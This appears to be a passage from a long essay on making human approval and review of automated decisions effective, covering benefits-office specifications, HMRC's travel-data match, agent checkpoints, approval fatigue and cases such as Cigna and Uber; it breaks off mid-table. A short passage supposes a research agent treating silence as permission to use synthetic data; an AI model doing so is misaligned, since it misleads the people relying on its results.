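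Before Lavingia arrived, VA employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. If similar limits applied to the later reviews of his list, reviewers had little chance to correct a misleading label. Before the run, an expert could have read 30 contracts in only 15 hours, at half an hour each. She could not have learned from the specification whether the gene-sequencing contract was worth keeping, so she would still have needed to ask someone who knew the laboratory.

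### A statement that someone can disagree with

The approver needs to understand the work more than the code, so the specification should be in plain language. A benefits specialist would find it almost impossible to object to "Identify non-compliant claimants using matched income data", but could ask about the first £200 of earnings if the specification said "Flag anyone whose recorded income last month was more than £100 above what she declared".

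The intended use should be just as specific about what happens to people. A specification for HMRC's Child Benefit match that ended with "open an enquiry" would have omitted that HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened one. It would also have omitted that, in the first rollout, HMRC sent everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 standard questions.

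The approver also needs to know how many people the run will affect. An approver who reads "we will wrongly tell about 200 people that they owe money" is more likely to ask what happens to those people than one who reads only "a 10 per cent error rate". After the run, the office can compare the results with its forecast. If it expected about 2,000 flags and the software produced 9,000, the office should not open the outputs until somebody knows why.

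### A trial on 30 cases

In a trial, staff apply the specification to a small part of the data and check whether the results are right. The office flags about one claimant in 20, so it needs to process about 600 claimants to get 30 flags. Staff should check these flags against evidence from outside the system, such as payslips, and keep them from caseworkers until the trial is over.

If each flag has the same chance *p* of being wrong, the probability that 30 flags contain at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. That is 96 per cent when *p* is 10 per cent, and 26 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent.

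| Share of flags that are wrong | Chance of at least one error in 30 | Chance of seven or more errors in 30 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 26% | Under 1% |
| 5% | 79% | Under 1% |
| 10% | 96% | 3% |
| 20% | Over 99% | 39% |
| 60% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Even if all 30 flags checked are correct, the error rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. The office would need to check about 300 flags to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error that affects 1 per cent of flags.

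The office needs to set a limit on errors before the trial. One flag in ten is wrong in an ordinary month, so finding an error is not enough to refuse the run. If the office refuses any specification with seven or more errors in 30 flags, it will wrongly reject a normal one about 3 per cent of the time. It will almost always catch a rule that makes 60 per cent of flags wrong, but it will miss a rule that doubles the usual error rate to 20 per cent in about six trials out of ten. A thorough check costs £200 per flag, so 30 flags cost £6,000 and 300 cost £60,000. The larger sample therefore makes sense mainly for a new rule that could do a great deal of harm.

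The trial should also include some people the software did not flag, though a sample of 30 can reveal only a gross failure to detect overpayments. If 1 per cent of the other 38,000 claimants (380 people) were overpaid, a sample of 30 would usually include none of them.

Random samples easily miss small groups. If a group makes up 3 per cent of cases, about 40 per cent of random samples of 30 will include no one from it. In HMRC's rollout, people in Northern Ireland were particularly likely to have their payments wrongly suspended. Some had flown out from Northern Ireland and come home through Ireland and across the land border, so the travel data showed a departure and no return. Staff who know of such a group should deliberately add some of its members to the trial and count them separately.

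A pilot can harm the people it includes. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries in its 2024 pilot and judged 61 per cent of the claimants ineligible. That means HMRC also suspended payments to roughly 1,400 people whom it did not find ineligible. It could have learned much of the same by checking claimants' eligibility while their payments continued.

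### Approval of one exact specification

In May 2025, a workshop of operations, analysis and policy staff decided to drop the early payroll check and lengthen the letter. In June, HMRC asked a cross-government board to approve a wider rollout, citing the pilot. The board's remit covered data sharing, so HMRC did not have to tell it about the changes to the process. The board recommended the rollout based on the pilot, which had tested the process before those changes.

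A key reason HMRC dropped the check was that telling real British employment from other payroll entries takes judgment, and the experienced staff it had planned to use were not yet available. The government's shorter explanation was that HMRC left out the check to streamline the process (UK Parliament, 2025). Either reason might have persuaded an approver to delay or shrink the rollout.

A 30-case trial of the new version would probably have revealed the problem. The payroll check had removed 12 per cent of matches in the pilot. If that share held, a sample of 30 matches would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one person the check would have removed. HMRC did not have enough experienced staff to check 23,794 people, but they could have checked 30 very quickly.

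The auditors also found that HMRC had not appointed a single senior owner, and that staff at the workshop had felt they had the authority to make the changes themselves. The approver should be one named person, since members of a group can each assume that someone else has checked the details. She needs authority to refuse without persuading whoever asked for the run. A manager with a target for money recovered is a poor choice, because refusing would count against her.

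Her approval should apply only to the specification she saw, and lapse if anyone changes the question, population, data, method, threshold or use. Software can enforce part of this by calculating a fingerprint, a short code that changes when anyone edits the specification file, and blocking the analysis unless the code matches the approved one. This would catch an edited threshold, but it would have missed HMRC's third change, in which the Home Office searched five years of travel data instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, partly because the share of claimants matched was about the same as before. To catch this, the specification should state the expected date range, and the software should check the incoming data against it.

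Under a strict rule, even correcting a spelling mistake in a column heading could cancel an approval. The office can list harmless changes in advance, but the person making a change should not decide whether it matters. HMRC described removing the early check as moving it to the end of the enquiry, which could easily pass for a harmless reordering of work. But the order was crucial for claimants, because HMRC suspended their payments at the start of the enquiry.

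An approval also needs an expiry date, because benefit rules may change in April, or the tax authority may start recording bonuses differently, while the office's specification stays the same. Six months is reasonable for a monthly run, while a one-off analysis needs approval for only one run. The approver can also limit how many people the analysis affects. When HMRC relaunched its match in March 2026, it opened no more than 50 new cases a week, then raised the number to 100 in the second half of April. At that pace, a mistake affects far fewer people before staff notice it than in a rollout that opens 23,794 enquiries in about three months.

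### If nobody answers

If the approval expires while the approver is on leave and the next run is due on Monday, the office can either let the run start unless someone objects or hold it until someone agrees.

There is a good case for letting the analysis start even if the official hasn't confirmed it. If the same software also finds people the office has underpaid, 500 claimants may go without money they are owed because one official didn't open an email. Holding runs by default also lets an official block a policy indefinitely without giving a reason. And when several runs are waiting, whoever returns to the queue may approve them all in ten minutes.

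The main argument for holding is that approval by silence looks the same whether the approver read the specification carefully or never received it. Someone who wants a doubtful run to go ahead can send the request when the approver is unlikely to see it, such as the last afternoon before Christmas. Silence may also mean the approver has doubts, since people tend to put off requests they don't understand or feel uneasy about.

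On the previous section's figures, holding the overpayment run looks worthwhile. Acting on the flags gains £600,000 in an ordinary month and loses at least £1.4 million in a month with the wrong rule. Suppose a week's delay costs £10,000 and the approver would certainly recognise the wrong rule. Holding is then worthwhile if the chance of a wrong rule exceeds about one in 140. If she would recognise it only half the time, the threshold is about one in 70. The chance could easily be higher than that for a new specification, though it may not be for one that has worked properly for two years.

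The office can avoid most of the delay by letting the software run on Monday and keeping the outputs closed until the approver decides on Thursday. If she agrees, the flags are ready, and if she refuses, staff delete them. This doesn't work when the run itself has effects that deleting the output can't undo. For example, an agent might email employers, spend money or open medical records while it gathers data.

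If the approver doesn't reply, any new or changed analysis that could take something away from people should therefore wait. A deputy should be able to answer in the approver's place, and an unanswered request should go to someone more senior on a set date. Running without a reply is easier to defend when the analysis is unchanged and only gives people money, if the office limits the total and later checks a sample. The office should put both rules in writing before the approver goes on leave, because a manager with a deadline is likely to treat silence as consent.

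### A confirmation record

The benefits office could fit its approval on one page. The names and figures in this record are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which claimants received too much last month because their income was higher than they declared? |
| Population | The 40,000 people who claimed for the whole month |
| Data | Claimants' declarations and the tax authority's income records for the same month, joined by national insurance number |
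| Method and threshold | Subtract declared from recorded income. Ignore the first £200 of earnings. Flag differences above £100. Do not estimate monthly income from annual figures. |
| Use | Caseworkers compare each flag with a payslip and decide whether to reduce the next payment. The software cannot change payments. |
| Other uses | None. Fraud investigators may not use the flags without a new approval. |
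| Expected result | 1,700 to 2,300 flags, about 200 of them wrong. Outside this range, the outputs stay closed. |
| Likely harm | A wrong reduction may leave someone unable to pay rent. |
| Trial | 4 of 30 flags were wrong (limit: 6). None of 30 unflagged claimants had been overpaid. |
| Known weakness | A salary that an employer filed twice looks like a pay rise. |
| Approver | Joan Pritchard, head of payment accuracy. Deputy: Martin Hale. Either may refuse. |
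| Decision | Approved on 28 September 2026 for version 7, fingerprint 4C1F-09A2 |
| Valid until | 31 March 2027, or until anyone changes the question, population, data, method, threshold or use |
| If nobody answers | The run waits. The request goes to the deputy after two working days and to the director after five. |

The entry for known weaknesses is useful to caseworkers as well as the approver, because it shows which errors caseworkers still need to look for after the confirmation. The entry for other uses matters because a flag that was good enough to prompt a question about a payslip may later be included in a fraud file, where an investigator could treat it as evidence.

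Four of the 30 flags in the trial were wrong. That is 13 per cent, slightly more than the usual 10, but at the usual rate four or more errors would occur by chance about a third of the time. The error rate alone is therefore no reason for Pritchard to refuse. She should refuse if all four errors have the same cause, such as a bonus in the wrong month, since that would suggest a fault in the rule.

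### How well people judge plans

Even a careful record helps little if approvers cannot recognise a bad plan. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Plan-Then-Execute* with 248 people recruited online and an agent that used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight, and then carried it out in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action as the agent worked, do both, or do neither.

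Three of the six plans had faults. In the currency task, the agent had to buy euros and sell dollars, but its plan put both transactions in one step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction. The unedited plan never succeeded, yet 80 to 89 per cent of the people who could not edit it trusted it to produce the right result. When participants could edit the plan, the task succeeded 10 to 13 per cent of the time, and most people missed the fault or did not fix it.

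Participants' editing also lowered the quality scores of the three faultless plans, from 5 out of 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. Across all six tasks, results were correct 54 per cent of the time without human involvement and 56 per cent with both kinds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who worked on plans reported more mental demand and frustration.

Some of the misplaced trust is less serious than it looks. He and colleagues counted trust as mistaken whenever a plan was imperfect, but one imperfect plan, for paying a credit card bill, still led to the right result 78 per cent of the time without human involvement. Participants were also new to the plan format and had little at stake, earning a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. A benefits specialist who reviews a rule she uses every day should do better. Still, it seems wise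 for an approver to return a faulty specification with comments instead of rewriting it herself, so that the analyst can test the correction.

Experienced analysts make similar mistakes. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2024) describes a study in which 18 people who regularly analysed data worked on six tasks that the study's AI tools always got wrong without help. One task was to find the best-paid remote jobs at American companies in a dataset with inconsistent country codes. Each participant used three versions of the tool. The first worked like an ordinary chatbot, the second let them see and edit its assumptions and whole plan before it wrote any code, and the third did this one step at a time.

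Participants felt more in control and found the results easier to check with the two editable versions. But in 31 of 108 attempts, they said they had finished while errors remained, even though the researchers had told them that finding errors was their responsibility. This happened 13 times with the chatbot, 10 times with the whole plan and 8 times with the step-by-step version. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 36 attempts per version, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

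Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones would probably avoid many of these faults. It is less clear that people would recognise the faults that remain, especially in otherwise excellent plans. People's confidence is also a poor guide to how well they have checked a plan. The analysts felt more in control when they could edit the plan, but did not clearly find more errors, while He and colleagues found that involvement in planning and execution made people less confident in their decisions. A trial is therefore still needed when an approver feels she has understood the specification.

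### Research agents and NORA

An agent that carries out a whole research project makes too many choices for one approval at the start. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *NORA*, describe an agent for geographical research that can search the literature, collect data, run an analysis and write a paper. It works on its own between nine kinds of checkpoint:

- an opening interview about the topic and its limits;
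- the choice of research idea;
- downloads that need a login or access key, or that exceed a size limit;
- any use of synthetic data in place of real data;
- guidance between rounds of automated criticism;
- problems that block the work;
- the report of findings, before the agent writes the paper;
- certain generated diagrams;
- final submission.

The first four items concern what goes into the analysis. Synthetic data is a particularly good reason to stop, since a paper based on invented figures could look complete and convincing. In a study of crime in Atlanta, the agent reported that it could not download the police records, and the researcher supplied a file from the police department. If the agent had taken her silence as permission to use synthetic data, she might have woken up to a finished analysis based on invented crimes.

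Refusing an agent's request can also improve the work. In a study of flood risk in North Wildwood, New Jersey, the agent used old street-view photographs to estimate how high the ground floors of houses were. When it asked for an access key to an outside source of elevation data, the researcher refused and told it to use the elevation stored with each photograph, which was simpler.

In the same study, the agent did not notice that its list of buildings was incomplete. The list came from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, which had 1,078 buildings for the town but was missing many properties. The agent therefore overlooked roughly 80 photographs that it could have retrieved, and this affected every later statistic. None of the nine checkpoints specifically covers whether the data include the whole population. A line in the specification comparing the number of buildings on the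 map with the number in the property register would probably have shown that properties were missing.

The researcher in the flood study intervened about a dozen times, and the researcher in the Atlanta study intervened seven times. Many of these interventions supplied information or corrected a method, rather than just approving or refusing. For an agent like NORA, confirmation before the run is therefore more like a conversation at a few agreed points than a single sign-off. Both cases come from NORA's developers and do not show how well the checkpoints would work for a busy user who knows less about geography.

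### Approval fatigue

More checkpoints do not necessarily mean more scrutiny, because people who have to approve too often stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A travel task in an experiment by He and colleagues shows the danger of this. The agent's plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. Only 3 to 6 per cent of results were correct without human involvement at that stage, compared with 22 to 23 per cent when participants could intervene.

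People do intervene under some conditions. Of the 124 participants who could correct the agent's actions, 114 tried to change at least one. But they had only six tasks and were looking for mistakes, whereas a programmer may work with an agent all day for months. The amount of material also matters. In preliminary sessions for the data-analysis study, the 15 analysts often lost track of what the AI tool had assumed earlier. They received an average of 20 responses each, and a typical response had 24 lines of code and 134 words of explanation.

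Fatigue is hard to avoid when nearly all of an agent's requests deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 300 requests a week and one is harmful. A reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 299 times and may not learn of the mistake for weeks. Spending 20 seconds on each request would take her 100 minutes a week to find one problem.

People learn to ignore warnings for much the same reason. If nearly every warning turns out to be a false alarm, it is reasonable to dismiss the next one, and people will probably also dismiss a warning about a real danger if it looks like the others. Making the text longer or the button a brighter red does little to reduce the rate of false alarms.

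It is better to ask less often, and only where a wrong answer would matter. If the agent needed permission for just six of its 60 daily requests, the user could spend three minutes on each and still use slightly less time overall, 90 minutes a week. If the harmful request were among the six, she would have nine times as long to notice it. This works only if the rule for choosing the six is good, since nobody would see a harmful request among the other 54. The rule should depend on consequences that software can recognise, such as deleting records, contacting a claimant or opening medical files. If the agent chose using its own estimate of risk, nobody would check the harmful requests it wrongly judged to be safe.

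In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a specification that sets out which tools and data an agent may use, what it may change and where it must pause for a person. Separate software enforces those limits. The benefits office could let an agent read two named income tables and try thresholds between £100 and £250, but give it no access to payments. The agent could then test 50 combinations without asking, but would have to stop before using a third table or a threshold of £50. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of some of these mechanisms, but enforcing limits does not ensure that they are well chosen.

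The approver then has fewer decisions to make, but each one covers more of the agent's work, so it is worth slowing her down. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate points of friction and rotating the people who oversee agents. In the benefits office, Pritchard could write down how many flags she expects before seeing the analyst's forecast. If she writes 2,000 and the forecast is 9,000, she has a reason to reread the threshold.

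## What makes human review of an output effective

In the benefits office, Joan Pritchard can refuse a bad threshold before the run, but no specification will show her that an employer filed one claimant's salary twice. A caseworker has to find that error by reviewing the flag. She has a realistic chance only if four conditions hold:

- She has evidence beyond the output, such as a payslip.
- She has enough time to read it.
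- She is competent, meaning that she understands both the benefit rules and the ways in which the software goes wrong.
- She has the authority to overrule the software, and doing so does not count against her.

A reviewer needs time, evidence and the freedom to disagree, and more of one rarely makes up for the lack of another. For example, a caseworker checking an automated flag for increased income may have a whole afternoon, but without the payslip she can't tell whether a salary was counted twice or went up. Even if she has the payslip and finds a duplicate, she may confirm the flag if her manager marks her down for every rejection.

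### The British guidance

The conditions draw on the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). Under UK law, a significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" is solely automated, and the organisation owes the person the safeguards described earlier. For involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point when she can still affect the outcome;
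- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should review every decision, since a spot check leaves the unchecked decisions without any human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*.

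The ICO's criteria cover when the review happens, but not how long it should take or what happens to reviewers who often disagree with the output. An employer could therefore give a manager full formal authority but assign them 500 files a day, leaving little time to review each one.

The criterion on data is also less demanding than it may seem. In one ICO example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock is ten minutes fast, the data will still support the flag, and the manager would need to ask the employee or check another record to discover the error. The ICO expects reviewers to consider new evidence when someone challenges a decision. Seeking it before deciding would also be sensible, at least when a mistake would have serious consequences.

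### Recruiters who skip the low scores

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* shows how one manager can review some candidates properly and others hardly at all. It draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers took part voluntarily, and the work was not an audit or investigation, so it cannot establish how common the problem is across the economy. But employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than average.

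Most of these employers classed their tools as decision support because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. It also reports that employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications.

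In a case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green and gives a manager everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked to reject each candidate.

As in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, a manager's careful review of some files does not count as review of the others. The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or accept that some decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards to them. The second option is often more honest, and rejected candidates at least learn that they can ask for a person to review their case.

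Employers' descriptions of their checking are therefore weak evidence. In a survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and 2 per cent reported no oversight. Many of the recruiters would presumably have said they checked too.

### Fifty seconds per case

A simple calculation can show that a promised review is impossible. A seven-hour working day has 25,200 seconds, so a reviewer with 500 cases a day has about 50 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If she needs 20 seconds to open a file and record a decision, she has 30 seconds left to read. At 240 words a minute, she can read about 120 words.

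The average can also hide how she divides her time. She might spend 20 seconds on each of 450 low-scoring candidates, which leaves almost five and a half minutes for each of the other 50. An auditor who saw only her notes on those 50 might conclude she was thorough. The employer should therefore compare the time reviewers spend on cases they approve and cases they reject, and on high and low scores.

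A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case can review 42 a day, so an employer with 500 cases a day would need 12 reviewers. If it can't afford them, it could review fewer outputs, but it should not describe the rest as reviewed.

Sufficient time is only a minimum requirement for effective review. A long review time doesn't prove that anyone read the evidence, since a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes while she answers email. Short review times can show that nobody read it, although an expert may spot an obvious error in 15 seconds.

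### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, a large American health insurer, had doctors sign denials far faster than they could read medical records. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes a system called PxDx. It checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was on a list of those Cigna would pay for given the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches.

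Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even at three minutes per claim, reviewing them would have taken 15,000 hours, the full working time of about 47 doctors for those two months.

The doctors had medical training and formal authority, so Cigna at least partly met two of the four conditions. But they had no time, and without opening the patient's records they had no evidence in the batch beyond the mismatch, so their expertise was of little use.

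Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures. It also pointed out that the review happened after treatment, so it did not stop anyone from receiving care. This is less harmful than refusing an operation in advance, though patients could still have to pay the bill.

A cheap test that plainly falls outside a policy is arguably not worth three minutes of anyone's time. That is a reason to automate the denial openly, where the law allows it, and to make it easy to contest. Having a doctor sign the denial without reviewing the case adds cost but no check, and it may discourage a patient from appealing because she believes a doctor has considered her case. Cigna had estimated that only about 5 per cent of patients would appeal.

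### The nH Predict targets

Staff can have the records, time and training to review an output and still feel unable to disagree with it. The tool nH Predict compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that manages such care for Medicare Advantage plans. The US government funds these private insurance plans, mainly for people over 65.

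*UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, STAT, 2023) reports that naviHealth set its staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the algorithm's prediction, and later narrowed the target to 1 per cent.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, a margin of 1 per cent is less than five hours. Even when applied to a whole caseload, the target leaves little room for judgment. If a case manager has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total, her margin is 10 days. One patient who catches pneumonia and needs 10 extra days uses all of it. She can then approve a second long stay only by missing her target or sending someone else home early.

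Such a target also makes the evidence about the tool's accuracy unreliable. If staff end stays near the predicted date, the predictions will look accurate whether or not the patients were ready to leave.

The insurer has a legitimate interest in limiting long stays, because nursing homes paid by the day have a reason to keep patients longer than necessary. A prediction based on many earlier patients can help staff notice when this happens. But the insurer could instead track how many patients return to hospital or lose the ability to walk, which would not penalise a case manager for a correct exception.

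UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Both accounts could be partly true, because a doctor might formally apply Medicare's criteria but do so on a date chosen by a case manager. Testing the defence would require knowing how often doctors extended a stay beyond the prediction, and what happened to the staff who recommended doing so.

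The families of two patients who had died sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their complaint alleges an error rate of over 90 per cent, based on the share of appeals that patients won. It also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would go unexamined. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent and still be alarming. Reviewing a random sample of the 9,980 would give a much better estimate.

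In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. It did not decide at that stage whether the tool had replaced doctors' judgment.

### Uber's symbolic reviewers

Two Dutch cases involving Uber illustrate both kinds of failure. In a 2023 case, Uber said people had reviewed its decisions to dismiss drivers, but it could not show that the reviews mattered. In a 2026 case, the regulator found no human involvement.

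The first case concerned drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber told the court that its software only signalled possible fraud, and that one or more members of a risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that, under internal protocols, these employees had to look beyond the software's information for other facts that might confirm or rule out fraud.

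The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that Uber had not shown its investigations to be much more than "a purely symbolic act" (as translated in WageIndicator's *April 2023*), although on paper the process covers evidence and authority quite well. For three of the drivers, the court held that Uber had based its decisions solely on automated processing and so infringed Article 22 of the GDPR. The court also did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

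The judgment shows why a company should keep better evidence of human review than a protocol, though it does not prove that nobody in Kraków read the files. Uber, for example, could have produced records of cases in which an employee contacted a driver, considered his explanation and restored his account. Employers need similar proof to rebut a presumption of influence under Colorado's rules.

Uber did not give the drivers the explanations the court had ordered. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each additional day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from ADCU, the drivers' union that helped bring the case.

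The second case, against Uber, was about whether anyone had reviewed the decisions at all. It began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The CNIL, the French regulator that passed on the complaints, refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to "the complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

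Uber disputes this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a way to challenge suspensions. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and temporary suspensions. Uber has appealed, and as of October no court had made a final decision.

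Uber might have had good reason to suspend a driver immediately if it believed he was cheating passengers, and to review the case within hours, much like a bank's urgent fraud block. Low ratings accumulate over weeks, so it is harder to see why Uber could not wait for a person to review them. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports that the Dutch authority would accept human review if it were effective and could change the outcome.

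### What experiments find

Conditions such as time and authority make good review possible, but they don't guarantee that reviewers catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and suppliers shift blame to the employees who were supposed to catch the mistakes.

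Green proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all, and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting either. The public could then review that justification.

Green's evidence that oversight fails may mostly reflect how agencies usually arrange it, with little time and no independent information. Oversight might work better under better conditions, but that possibility supports his demand for evidence, since an agency that believes its reviewers are better than most can test them.

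The broadest experimental evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the two together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

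The average combines gains and losses, depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. The people who knew birds well seem to have been better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

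An organisation may still have reason to keep a reviewer when its software is more accurate on average. A caseworker who has only the software's data will probably make its results worse, but one who also has a payslip may be much better than the software at judging the flags that the payslip contradicts. The experiments also measured accuracy, which treats all errors alike, while the benefits office may reasonably accept several missed overpayments to avoid one wrongful recovery. Most of the AI systems in the experiments are now out of date, and stronger ones could make it harder for reviewers to improve the results.

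More recent studies suggest that people readily adopt a system's mistakes, including its biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between equally qualified job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants did too, and when the bias was severe they chose the favoured group in up to about 90 per cent of cases. They were online participants, not recruiters with careers at stake, but they were free to reject the recommendations.

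Training may not prevent reviewers from accepting an AI's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with AI advice, which they could ignore, and they knew that such systems make mistakes. Half the doctors received correct advice, while the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average scores were about 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second.

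People's competence can also decline while they use a system. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28 per cent of patients before the introduction and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Still, an organisation that relies on experts to catch its software's errors has reason to let them keep practising without the software.

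### Judging the case before seeing the output

The office can build the withheld-output test into everyday reviews by having each caseworker record her own judgment before she sees the flag. She can change her answer afterwards, but the office keeps both versions so it can see whether she often changes correct answers to match the software.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs, with 199 participants, that kept people from accepting AI advice immediately. One made participants decide before seeing the advice, one made them wait for it, and one made them ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its review screen by what staff like may choose a less effective one.

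Reviewers who record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer can also become too attached to their own. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they rejected some good advice along with the bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

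It sometimes makes little difference whether reviewers assess a case before or after seeing the AI's analysis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose cases with different kinds of help. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent on average, those who gave their own assessment first scored 82 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. An independent judgment prevents less harm when the AI's advice is good, and is most valuable when the advice is wrong and the reviewer has the knowledge or evidence to notice.

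In the benefits office, recording a provisional answer for each of 2,000 monthly flags would add only about 33 hours a month, assuming one minute each. Mixing in ordinary unflagged files to disguise the flagged ones would take longer. One for every four flagged files would add 500 files, or 250 hours a month at half an hour each. The office could do this for a random quarter of the work, which would reduce the extra review time to about 63 hours and still show how much the flags sway reviewers.

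The office also needs to decide what happens when the caseworker and the software disagree. Suppose, as in the earlier example, she catches 60 per cent of the 200 wrong flags and mistakenly clears 5 per cent of the 1,800 correct ones. They disagree about 210 cases, and the caseworker is right in 120 of them. Checking all 210 thoroughly at £200 each would cost £42,000 and save 90 valid recoveries worth £45,000 in total, so it would barely pay for itself. Telephone calls at £20 per case would be a much better use of money if they settled most of the disagreements.

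### Why the override rate misleads

Companies often cite the share of outputs that reviewers reject as a sign that their oversight works. This override rate is easy to collect, but it is 100 per cent minus the agreement rate discussed earlier, so it is equally ambiguous.

With *w* for the share of wrong flags and *f* for the share of correct flags cleared by mistake, as before, and *c* for the catch rate, the override rate is

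*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*.

| Reviewers | Flags that are wrong | Wrong flags caught | Correct flags cleared | Override rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
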